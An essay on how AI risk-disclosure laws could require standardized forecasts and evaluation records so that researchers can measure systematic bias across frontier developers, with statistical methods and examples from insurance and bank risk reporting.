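# Designing AI disclosure mandates so outsiders can later study developers' systematic biases

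## What AI developers disclose about risk and what a systematic bias is

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish statements about how dangerous those models are. They describe harms a model could contribute to, report its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, say which scores would lead them to add safeguards, and sometimes estimate when a more dangerous model will arrive. For years they did this mostly by choice, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require much of it.

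Any of these statements can turn out wrong, but it is very hard to tell whether they are wrong in the same direction across companies when each company writes its documents in its own terms. So a disclosure mandate, a legal duty to publish or file such statements, has to cover the form of the answers as well as the topics, so that outside researchers can later collect the answers, compare them with what happened, and average the results.

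A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers usually set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets it at more than 10^26 operations and reserves most duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European threshold is lower, at 10^25. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with severe risks, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. With so few companies, a researcher would have too little data if incompatible wording made many of their answers unusable.

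### Four kinds of disclosure

A capability forecast is a dated statement of when, or how probably, a model will reach a defined level of ability. A crude example is "By the end of next year we expect to have a model that can break into a company's network without human help." Companies that sign the EU Code agree to make such forecasts for each risk that they divide into tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability tied to safeguards. They estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached, and they may give a range of dates or a full probability distribution. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, included a section on "estimated timelines to higher tiers" in a sample framework for an imaginary developer. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a related kind of prediction. Before evaluating a model, Meta outlines the capabilities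 it anticipates and picks comparable existing models as a reference class. This predicts what one planned model will be able to do, but gives no date at which a given ability will arrive.

A risk estimate gives the probability and severity of a defined harm, in words or numbers. The European Commission's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

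An evaluation threshold is the test result at which a developer says that a model needs stronger safeguards or must not be released. For example, the threshold could be a score of 80% on a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The score is a proxy for an ability that is harder to measure. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares company policies as of that December, one of Anthropic's tiers is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures that ability directly, so someone has to decide which test comes closest and what score counts as a pass.

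An evaluation result is a model's score on a test, such as completing 62 of 100 hacking exercises. A first-party result comes from the model's developer, and a third-party result comes from an outside tester. Both depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do through prompting, tools or extra training. With more elicitation, the same model may complete far more than 62 exercises.

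Developers usually set thresholds in a safety framework, a standing document on how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. Results appear in a model report, which covers a single model. Companies also call this a system card, model card or transparency report.

### Where the duties come from

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will impose much the same duties from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026),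 by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes that no other state had required one. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies have also made voluntary commitments. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen promised to publish safety frameworks; four more joined later, and METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

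CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes, found that all nine share four duties, which do not include forecasting: to have a safety framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to reduce them.

### Error and bias

Suppose five developers each forecast that they are 18 months away from a model that can run a serious cyberattack unaided. They get there after 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 months. All five erred in the same direction, overestimating the time by an average of eight months.

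Five other developers might also forecast 18 months but reach the level after 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26. Two of them missed by eight months, as much as the average miss in the first group, but the early and late arrivals cancel, so the average error is zero. These errors are random, whereas the first five developers showed what looks like a systematic bias, which is an average signed error that differs from zero across many statements. A signed error records the direction of a miss as well as its size.

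Each of the two groups contains a company that forecast 18 months and took 10. In one group, companies' forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, while in the other the errors show no consistent direction. Because the two companies have identical records, studying either one alone would not show which group it belongs to, so researchers need to pool records across companies to detect a systematic bias.

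A regulator can correct forecasts that consistently err in one direction by shifting every date to compensate. If the errors fall in both directions with no consistent pattern, shifting the dates improves some forecasts and worsens others, so the regulator can only allow a wider range around each one.

Five forecasts are weak evidence, though, especially since they may not be independent. Developers hire from the same pool of people and use similar methods, and the EU Code expressly lets them draw on forecasts that they produce together. A single unexpected advance in training could bring all five dates forward, and a researcher would then be counting one surprise five times. To distinguish a systematic bias from the effect of such a surprise, the researcher needs developers to answer the same question again in later years, because only a bias would persist.

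### Biases worth testing for

Developers' forecasts may err towards dates that are too late or too early. If capabilities keep arriving sooner than developers expected, forecasters may have made an honest mistake by extending an old trend while progress was speeding up, or they may have favoured distant dates to put off expensive safeguards and awkward questions from regulators. If capabilities keep arriving later than expected, engineers who watch a model improve every week may have overlooked the remaining obstacles, or a company that was raising money may have wanted to sound close to a breakthrough. Since developers have incentives to err in either direction, nobody should assume the direction in advance.

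The main worry with risk estimates is that they are too low. Analysts can only add up the routes to disaster they have thought of, and every route they miss counts as zero, which would push even honest estimates down. Developers also have a financial incentive to underestimate risk, because the estimate helps to decide whether a product ships. Under the EU Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and that same company stands to earn money from the model. Neither explanation is easy to check, because the harms are rare and a year without a catastrophe is compatible with almost any small probability.

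A third possible bias is that developers change thresholds as test results approach them. They may have a good reason, since a test can prove to be a poor proxy for the danger it was meant to detect, and developers should then replace it. They may also have a commercial reason, since crossing the threshold would delay a launch. Timing alone does not show which reason applies, because a company naturally examines a threshold most closely when a model is about to reach it, and may find real faults then. The direction of the changes is more informative. Developers who were simply learning about their tests should sometimes find a threshold too lax and tighten it, so if nearly all late revisions loosen thresholds, learning alone is an implausible explanation.

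Outside testers sometimes fail to reproduce the scores that developers report for their own models. Differences in elicitation can produce such gaps without bad faith. A developer's staff know the model and can test versions without the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests, so their scores may well be higher. The effect of self-interest depends on the test. A company would like a high score in programming, which customers read about, and a low one in weapons biology, where a high score could trigger safeguards. If an outside tester with poorer access gets more dangerous behaviour out of a model than its developer did, the difference needs explaining, though the explanation may be innocent. For instance, the outsider may have tested months later with better tools.

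*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues for the self-interested reading by comparing AI companies that evaluate their own products to companies that audit their own accounts. This argument about incentives is a good reason to look for a gap, but it doesn't measure one. The outside results also need careful interpretation. Developers choose who gets access to their models and in what form, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. The researchers who publish are therefore unlikely to be a random sample of those who wanted to test the models.

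In all these cases, a persistent bias in the numbers would not establish motive, because innocent and self-interested explanations often predict errors in the same direction. For many purposes, the motive hardly matters. If capabilities arrive eight months ahead of forecast, safeguards need to be ready eight months sooner, whatever the forecasters' motives.

### Checking one company and pooling many

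Most people who read these disclosures want to know whether a particular company kept its commitments. This kind of reading, a compliance reading, requires in-depth information about that company: its framework, evidence of what its staff did, and preferably the passages it redacted before publication. The Illinois audit is of this type. METR explains in a guide to the laws that the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe.

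Graders who compare many companies often score the quality of the companies' documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 780 pairs of provider and criterion, using criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found a median score of 18%. These scores are useful for judging the documents, but a company with an excellent document could still forecast badly year after year.

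Field-level analysis, the statistical study of statements from many developers, needs much less depth, but the statements must be in the same form. For example, one developer might forecast a dangerous cyber capability "within two years", a second might give a median of 18 months, a third might write "not before 2028" and a fourth might expect it "in the next model generation". An auditor might accept all four because each company has supplied an estimate, but a researcher cannot average them.

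Identical forecasts from two developers may refer to different events. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk concerns help to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's first level for the same risks concerns added expected harm "at severe scale", measured against a world without generative AI. If both companies forecast reaching their respective levels in 18 months and one reached its level in ten, that would not show whether the other's forecast was accurate. The two errors should not be averaged until someone has shown that the levels match. Making the forecasts comparable requires a common question, which is an identically worded item that every developer must answer on the same date. It also requires a rule, fixed in advance, for resolution, the later finding of whether the event happened.

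Researchers can partly standardize disclosures after developers publish them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) applied one coding scheme to 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later reports from developers and outsiders. This works for measuring coverage, such as how often companies report on privacy or environmental impact, because a coder can tell from almost any document whether it discusses a topic. But coding cannot recover a probability that the developer never wrote down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A company can comply with such a framework, but researchers have no numbers for tracking whether its thresholds drifted.

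Lawmakers have recognized part of this problem. The California and New York legislatures both wrote into their acts that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure was necessary. Illinois requires summaries in machine-readable form, which saves researchers some copying, but two companies can still mean different things by a word like "moderate."

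Developers and regulators could both use findings about bias. Under the EU Code, a developer must add a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when setting that margin. At present each developer has mainly its own short history to consult. If a company with the invented record above next forecast 18 months, it would have grounds to prepare its safeguards for month 10, or for month 8 if it wanted to cover the earliest case. The AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports, could ask any company that did otherwise to explain why. The experts who led the drafting of the Code urged the office to set up a technical foresight unit, complaining that nobody there had the job of following the frontier. Such a unit would be well suited to analyze developers' biases.

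Auditors would use the findings to decide what to examine first. If developers' own scores tend to run low on one type of test, an auditor with limited time should start with the records of that test. Developers may learn the most, because a company whose three forecasts all missed in the same direction cannot tell whether its method was bad or it was unlucky until it sees how its competitors did.

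## How bias is measured from many developers' statements

A developer can compare its record with its competitors' only after someone converts all the statements into errors on a common scale. The arithmetic is simplest for a yes-or-no claim with a probability attached, such as a 30% chance that some company will release a model that passes a given hacking test by the end of next year.

If p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the signed error is p − o. A developer that stated 30% has an error of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 − 0 = +0.3 if it doesn't. A single error is very little evidence of bias, because any forecast between 0% and 100% has some error whether or not the event happens.

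The average of many errors is more useful than a single error. Suppose a developer states a 30% probability for each of ten events. Each event that happens gives an error of −0.7 (0.3 − 1), and each that doesn't gives +0.3. If three events happen, the errors add up to zero. If five happen, they add up to −2, an average of −0.2. This average is called the mean signed error, and it equals the average stated probability minus the share of events that happened. A negative value means that the developer's probabilities were too low on average. Forecasts of quantities and dates also have signed errors, but date forecasts need other methods while the event is still pending.

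A developer's forecasts can be bad even when their mean signed error is zero. Suppose the events that a developer rates at 10% happen 30% of the time, and the events it rates at 90% happen 70% of the time. The errors of −0.2 and +0.2 cancel, so researchers also check calibration at each level of probability. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) explains calibration with the example of rain: it should rain on a fraction p of the many days when a forecaster gives rain a probability p.

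### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, introduced at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) to grade weather forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. But the score alone can't show the direction of a bias, because squaring removes the sign, and a developer that states probabilities 12 points too low gets the same penalty as one that states them 12 points too high.

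Meteorologists split the score into three terms:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, a researcher groups the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, so smaller is better. The resolution term is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so larger is better. Resolution here means how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, not finding out whether a forecast event happened. The uncertainty term is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of events that happened, so it doesn't depend on the forecasts.

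Suppose developers state 30% for every event and 42% of the events happen. The calibration term is (0.30 − 0.42)² = 0.0144. There is only one group, so the resolution term is zero. Uncertainty is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436, and the Brier score is 0.258. Suppose instead that they state 10% for half the events, of which 22% happen, and 50% for the other half, of which 62% happen. The averages are still 30% and 42%, so the bias is the same. The calibration term is also still 0.0144, but the resolution term rises to 0.04 and the score improves to 0.218 because the developers now distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

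A regulator could correct that bias by adding 12 points to every forecast. Zhu and Ebert, specialists in checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can never improve resolution. Good calibration is also easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. In this example, a developer that states 42% for every event would be perfectly calibrated but would tell readers nothing about which events to prepare for.

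Raw Brier scores are also a poor way to rank developers that answered different questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b). That score is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so a developer could look five times as accurate by answering questions about rarer events.

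The split needs plenty of data too. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that computing it from a finite archive overstates how much recalibration would help. With 48 events in five groups with forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average have a calibration term of about 0.02 by chance. That is more than the 0.0144 produced by the real 12-point bias above. A study of a few dozen events should therefore start with the mean signed error, which needs no groups.

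### Splitting each error into parts

A developer's forecast may have missed because the whole industry is too relaxed, because this developer is more relaxed than its rivals, or because the event surprised everyone. A multilevel model separates these by treating each error as a sum:

error = industry-wide bias + developer effect + question effect + noise

The industry-wide bias is a single number, and each developer and each question has its own effect. The developer effects must average zero, and so must the question effects. Otherwise the split between the industry-wide bias and these effects would be arbitrary, because an analyst could add five points to every developer effect, subtract five from the industry-wide bias, and get the same errors.

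If a developer stated a 25% probability for an event that then happened, its error was −0.75. The model might assign −0.12 of that error to the industry, −0.05 to the developer, −0.50 to the question and −0.08 to noise. The question effect is large because the event happened, which made every developer's error on that question negative.

A regulator deciding whether to adjust every company's forecasts needs the industry-wide bias. An auditor can use developer effects to choose which company to examine first. Question effects identify the events that surprised everyone, and if these cluster in one area, such as cyberattacks, forecasters are probably all overlooking something in that area. A regulator can use the size of the noise to decide how much margin to leave around a single forecast after making every other correction.

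The model also reduces the risk of reading too much into a short record. Suppose true developer effects typically differ by about 5 points and noise on a single question is about 15 points. A developer that scores 10 points below its peers on 8 questions has probably had some bad luck, and the model estimates its effect at about 5 points below. If it is still 10 points below after 48 questions, the estimate rises to over 8 points below.

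In two studies where several AI forecasting systems answered the same questions, scores varied much more with the question than with the system. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared 12 methods on 400 questions and attributed 62.2% of the variation in scores to the question and 2.7% to the method, with 35.1% left over. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, compared seven models on 40 questions and attributed 85.2% to the question and 0.5% to the model. Both studies measured accuracy rather than signed error, and companies may differ from each other more than these systems do. But if questions matter roughly as much for developers, any difference in scores between two companies that answer different questions will be mostly due to the questions.

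### How much 288 forecasts are worth

Suppose 6 developers answer 8 common questions in each of 6 yearly rounds, producing 288 forecasts. The average forecast is 30%, but 42% of the events happen, so the mean signed error is −12 percentage points. That error could reflect bias or chance.

The standard error is the typical distance by which luck alone moves an average. If 30% were the right probability and all 288 outcomes were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 288, or 2.7 points. The 12-point gap would then be about 4.4 standard errors, and luck would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 100,000 times.

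But the developers all answered the same questions, so the data contain only 8 × 6 = 48 events, each counted six times. If 30% were right, about 14 of the 48 should have happened. About 20 did, so the whole finding depends on six extra events. Recomputing the standard error with 48 in place of 288 gives 6.6 points, which reduces the gap to about 1.8 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance roughly 7% of the time.

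When observations come in groups of M, and any two members of a group have correlation ρ, the true variance of the average is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times the variance computed as if they were independent. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, call this ratio the Moulton factor. Here M is 6. If all the developers state the same probability for the same event, their errors are identical, so ρ is 1 and the factor is 6. The standard error then grows by the square root of 6, about 2.4, and the gap shrinks from 4.4 standard errors to 1.8. When developers disagree, ρ is lower and the gap shrinks less. At ρ = 0.5 it would be about 2.4 standard errors.

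Repeating questions weakens the evidence further. If developers answer the same 8 questions every year, a question about an ability that arrives early may have the same outcome in several rounds. In the worst case, every question has the same outcome in all six rounds, leaving only 8 separate outcomes instead of 48.

| Assumption | Separate outcomes | Standard error | 12-point gap in standard errors |
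|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast concerns its own event | 288 | 2.7 points | 4.4 |
| Six developers forecast the same events | 48 | 6.6 points | 1.8 |
| Each question also comes out the same way in every round | 8 | 16.2 points | 0.7 |

The true figure for repeated questions would lie somewhere between the last two rows. Murphy's data have a mild version of this problem, since only 355 of the 400 questions are distinct. Murphy warns that repeats may be dependent even when an analysis treats them separately. Ordinary model tests have the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times the naive one.

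Adding a seventh developer to this example would add 48 forecasts but no new events. Asking 24 different questions a round instead of 8 would give 144 events, and the same gap would then be about 3.1 standard errors. A legislator who wants evidence about the industry as a whole should therefore require answers to more questions before requiring more companies to report.

The Forecasting Research Institute encountered this problem with real AI forecasts, as described in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) made predictions, and 38 of the questions had resolved when the institute analysed them. Four of those 38 questions were about AI: three on standard test scores and one on gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than most of the forecasters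 expected. The experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%, a mean signed error of about −0.75. The superforecasters did worse, giving the actual results an average probability of 9.7%.

If the four outcomes were independent and the experts' probabilities were right, all four would happen about one time in 500. But fast general progress in language models could have caused all of them, and if they tended to happen together, the chance could be as high as 8.6%, the probability of the least likely one. The large number of forecasters doesn't help decide between those figures. The same people also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so a researcher who averaged over all technologies would have understated their bias about AI.

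### Common questions and questions about a developer's own models

Common questions are a weak instrument for measuring the industry's bias, but a very good one for comparing developers. Suppose developer A gives a dangerous event 20% and developer B gives it 45%. If the event happens, their errors are −0.80 and −0.55. If it doesn't, they are +0.20 and +0.45. Either way A's error is 0.25 lower. In symbols:

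(p_A − o) − (p_B − o) = p_A − p_B

When developers A and B answer the same question, the difference between their errors doesn't depend on the outcome. A researcher can therefore measure how relaxed A is relative to B on the day they file, years before anyone knows who was right. If A's answers to the same 48 questions average 10 points below B's, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average difference is about 2 points.

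However, the same subtraction cancels the industry-wide bias. A regulator could rank every developer from most to least relaxed in the first week without knowing whether all of them were too relaxed. Accuracy doesn't cancel, but small differences in it could be due to luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that when two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. Over 48 questions, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.03.

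The alternative is to ask each developer about its own models, for example whether its next model will pass the hacking test within three months of release. Signatories to the EU Code make forecasts of this kind. Six developers answering 8 such questions in 6 rounds would produce 288 separate outcomes. The 12-point gap could then be close to the original 4.4 standard errors, but it would probably be fewer, because one advance in training can improve every company's models. If the six developers' errors on corresponding questions had a correlation of 0.2, the gap would be about 3.1 standard errors.

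Developers are harder to compare when each forecasts its own events. A's and B's outcomes are different events, so they don't cancel when one developer's error is subtracted from the other's, and A may state a lower probability simply because its model is weaker. With 48 forecasts each, the standard error of the difference between two developers' mean errors is over 9 points, compared with 2 for common questions. A developer can also influence whether its own event happens, by delaying a release or choosing how hard to test. A mandate meant to measure both the industry's bias and the differences between developers needs both types of question.

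### What a usable record contains

These calculations need six things from every record: the author, the date, the exact claim, the probability or number, the resolution rule and the outcome. A reporting form may include other fields, but if any of these six is missing, some step becomes impossible.

If a developer writes only "unlikely", researchers have no stated probability p from which to subtract the outcome o. If they don't know the outcome, they can only compare developers with one another. They need to confirm which events didn't happen as much as which did, and news coverage is a poor source for non-events. A researcher who could confirm only the events that happened would compute a mean error of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for a perfectly calibrated developer that always stated 30%.

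The outcomes cancel only if developers A and B forecast exactly the same claim. If A forecasts that a model will break into a company's network "without human help" and B forecasts that it will do so "with minimal guidance", the formula contains two different outcomes, which don't cancel.

Researchers need to know when each forecast was made, because an undated one might have been written after the event it describes. Even among honest forecasts, a developer that files in November knows ten months of news, including the summer's model releases, that a developer filing in January could not have known. The gap between their probabilities would reflect that news as well as any difference in optimism. Researchers also need dates to sort forecasts into rounds and check whether a bias persists.

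Without developers' names, analysts can still calculate the industry's average bias, but they cannot estimate how each developer differs from that average. They also cannot tell whether 288 forecasts came from six companies or mainly from one. A code could replace each name for statistical purposes, as long as each developer keeps the same code from year to year.

The resolution rule is the item drafters are most likely to leave vague, because it seems like a detail until someone disputes an outcome. In the worked example, 20 of the 48 events happened. Suppose loose rules left six outcomes open to argument, three counted as having happened and three as not. A strict reader would count 17 events as having happened, and a lenient one 23. The gap would be either 5 points (0.8 standard errors) or 18 points (2.7 standard errors), depending on how lenient the reader was.

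A good rule specifies the source and version of the data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* gives the example of a question about whether British economic growth in one quarter will exceed the previous quarter's. The question is resolved using the first estimate, which the Office for National Statistics publishes on a known day. The version matters because agencies revise their figures. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, did not find the irrationality that most earlier studies had found in professional price forecasts. Two of the four reasons they gave were that they compared forecasts with the data as first published, which avoids bias from later revisions, and that they allowed for errors correlated across forecasters. AI developers also revise test scores when they find faulty questions or better ways to elicit a model's abilities,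 so a rule should state which score counts.

### When the whole population is about a dozen companies

Textbook statistics treats data as a sample from a much larger population. A disclosure mandate could cover every frontier developer, in which case there would be no larger population. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) discusses the same problem for data on all 50 American states. If the question is purely descriptive and the data cover everyone, the answer is known exactly and the standard error should be zero. The answer is still uncertain if the question is about the process that generated the data, or about what would have happened under a different policy.

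If every developer answered, the statement "these developers' forecasts fell 12 points short of what happened in these six years" needs no standard error, because it is a historical fact. If some developers skipped questions, researchers could only put bounds on the shortfall. But a regulator who wants to adjust next year's forecasts needs to know whether the shortfall will continue, and including every developer doesn't settle that. For predictions, the uncertainty that matters is the variation from year to year, according to the statistics blog post *How does inference for next year's data differ* (2014).

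Six rounds give six data points for that purpose. Suppose 2, 5, 1, 4, 3 and 5 events happened in successive years, out of 8 each year. The developers expected 2.4 each time, so the count exceeded their expectation in four of the six years. The average gap across the six years is about 12 percentage points, or 1.4 standard errors. With so few years, the conventional 95% confidence level requires about 2.6. The regulator has a reason to lean towards higher probabilities next year, but not one strong enough to treat 12 points as a fixed correction.

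The small number of companies also makes the developer effects hard to generalize. If a researcher uses only six developers to estimate how much developers typically differ, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. With twelve developers, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times. Jenkins and Cardei had the same difficulty with seven models and cautioned that their data could barely identify the model's share of the variation.

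Collecting more forecasts from each company doesn't fix this. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) uses the European Union's member states to explain that when the number of groups is fixed, the usual grouped standard errors stay unreliable however many observations each group supplies. It quotes a rule of thumb that 42 groups are enough, though 20 may be enough if the groups are of equal size. A dozen developers are too few by either standard. The 48 events in the worked example would be enough if they are truly separate, which is another reason to write new questions for each round.

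With so few companies, one of them can also produce an apparent industry-wide bias. If five developers understate by 8 points and the sixth by 32, the average is again 12. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend leaving out each group in turn and reporting how the estimate changes. Without the sixth developer, the bias is 8 points, so a regulator who had added 12 to everyone's forecasts would have overcorrected the other five by 4 points each.

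## What mandated records revealed about bias in other industries

Insurers, banks and drug companies have filed forecasts or plans with regulators for decades, and researchers who searched the filings for bias have found it in both directions. How much they could learn depended on details of the forms, such as whether a company had to leave its old estimate visible next to the new one.

### Insurance: old estimates next to new ones

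At the end of a year, a property insurer doesn't know what that year's accidents will cost, because some claims take years to settle. It sets aside a loss reserve, an estimate of what it still has to pay. American insurers must also fill in Schedule P, a part of their annual statement to regulators. For each of the past ten years, they show what they have paid for that year's accidents and how their estimate of the total has changed.

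Suppose an insurer first estimates that its 2016 accidents will cost $100 million. It raises the estimate to $104 million a year later and to $112 million by 2025, when nearly every claim has been paid. The signed error of the first estimate is $100 million − $112 million = −$12 million, so the insurer set aside about 11% too little. Anyone with the insurers' Schedule P filings can repeat this subtraction for every insurer and every year. *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* (2014) points out that researchers who suspect managers of biasing a reported figure often can't observe the true value, but can work it out from Schedule P.

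Understating reserves makes an insurer look healthier than it is, so weak insurers have more to gain from doing it. Even after allowing for outside economic factors, Petroni (1992) found in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* that managers of financially weak insurers biased their reserves downwards relative to other insurers.

*Ignorance of Crowds* (2022) adds up individual companies' errors to measure the collective error of the industry. This collective error varies significantly between lines of business and over time, so a researcher who studied only a few years of commercial car insurance data could misjudge how insurers err in general.

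Insurers enter a single figure on the form, with no range around it, so researchers can measure the direction of the errors but can't test whether insurers knew how uncertain their estimates were. Until the last claim is paid, the outcome used to check the first estimate is partly the insurer's own newer estimate. A first estimate may also prove too low because managers deliberately set it low or because a court later raised the payouts for injuries. Petroni compared weak insurers with strong ones, which helps separate these causes, since a court decision should affect both groups.

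### Trading losses: the same probability for every bank

Banks that trade in financial markets calculate their value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. Days with larger losses are called exceptions. Regulators use VaR to decide how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) a bank must hold. Since capital is expensive, banks have a reason to report a low VaR.

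In Canada, however, the six largest banks reported risk figures that were far too high. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days and found that losses exceeded the reported figures only twice, when accurate figures would have been exceeded about 74 times. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%, depending on the bank, and attributed this partly to extreme caution and to a failure to account for gains in one part of a bank offsetting losses in another.

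Regulators were unlikely to notice this with their own test. They count a bank's exceptions over the past year and demand more capital if there are too many, so a bank with none passes no matter how much it overstates its VaR.

Neither the banks nor the regulators would supply the daily numbers, according to *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (Wang and Deng, 2006), an earlier student project by two of the same researchers. Wang and Deng instead wrote a program to read the values off graphs in the banks' annual reports. Toronto-Dominion left its actual trading revenue out of its 2004 and 2005 reports, and Scotiabank printed no graphs in two earlier ones. The graphs also used different definitions of profit. Two banks plotted what they had actually earned from trading, while the other four plotted what they would have earned by holding the previous day's portfolio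 unchanged. A regulator could have prevented these problems by requiring a table of the daily numbers with one definition of profit.

A later study, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017), pooled more banks over a longer period, using 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian institutions. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54, which is close to that, but the match disappears when the years are examined separately.

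| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied confidential daily data from five large American banks and found that the banks were much too cautious in calm years and not nearly cautious enough in the financial crisis. The two errors nearly cancelled, so four of the five banks had an exception rate statistically indistinguishable from 1% over the whole period, even though almost all the exceptions came during the crisis. The published version, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, adds that the banks became too cautious again afterwards.

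Part of the apparent caution came from comparing two different measures. VaR covers changes in the value of what a bank holds, but the daily profit figures also included fees, commissions and interest. That income hid some losses and so reduced the number of exceptions. Rules in force since 2013 require banks to leave it out of the comparison. The failure in the crisis had more to do with how the banks estimated risk. They used one to five years of market history, and their figures rose too slowly when markets changed.

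Honest mistakes of this sort would explain why exceptions rose in the crisis, but probably not which banks had most of them. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Banks with less capital may simply have had worse models, so the researchers also compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold, where incentives change abruptly but model quality probably doesn't. Regulators put banks with up to four exceptions in the past year in a green zone and those with five to nine in a yellow zone, where scrutiny is tighter and capital requirements are higher. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone already faces many of these consequences, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks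 just below it. A bank with five exceptions may have a slightly worse model than a bank with four, but it would be surprising if that explained such a large difference.

These studies could pool banks with different portfolios because every bank forecast the loss it would exceed on 1% of days. The expected number of exceptions is therefore the same for a cautious bank and a reckless one. But a count of exceptions doesn't show how large the losses were, so a loss one dollar over the forecast counts the same as a loss a billion dollars over it.

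Banks did not become more accurate as they published more. *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks* (Perignon and Smith, 2010) found that the amount of disclosure grew over the years, but its quality showed no sign of improvement.

### Several banks, one borrower

Banks often share a large loan, and each participant estimates the same quantity, the probability that the borrower will default within a year. American regulators collect these estimates through the Shared National Credit Program. Since 2009, large banks under the newer capital rules have had to file their estimates every quarter.

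Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' risk estimates for the same loans and found substantial disagreement, although only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the rest. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, had data on fifteen banks and 14,870 loans, so they could measure each bank's tendency more closely. They calculated how far each bank's estimate was from the median for each loan. One bank's default probabilities averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above.

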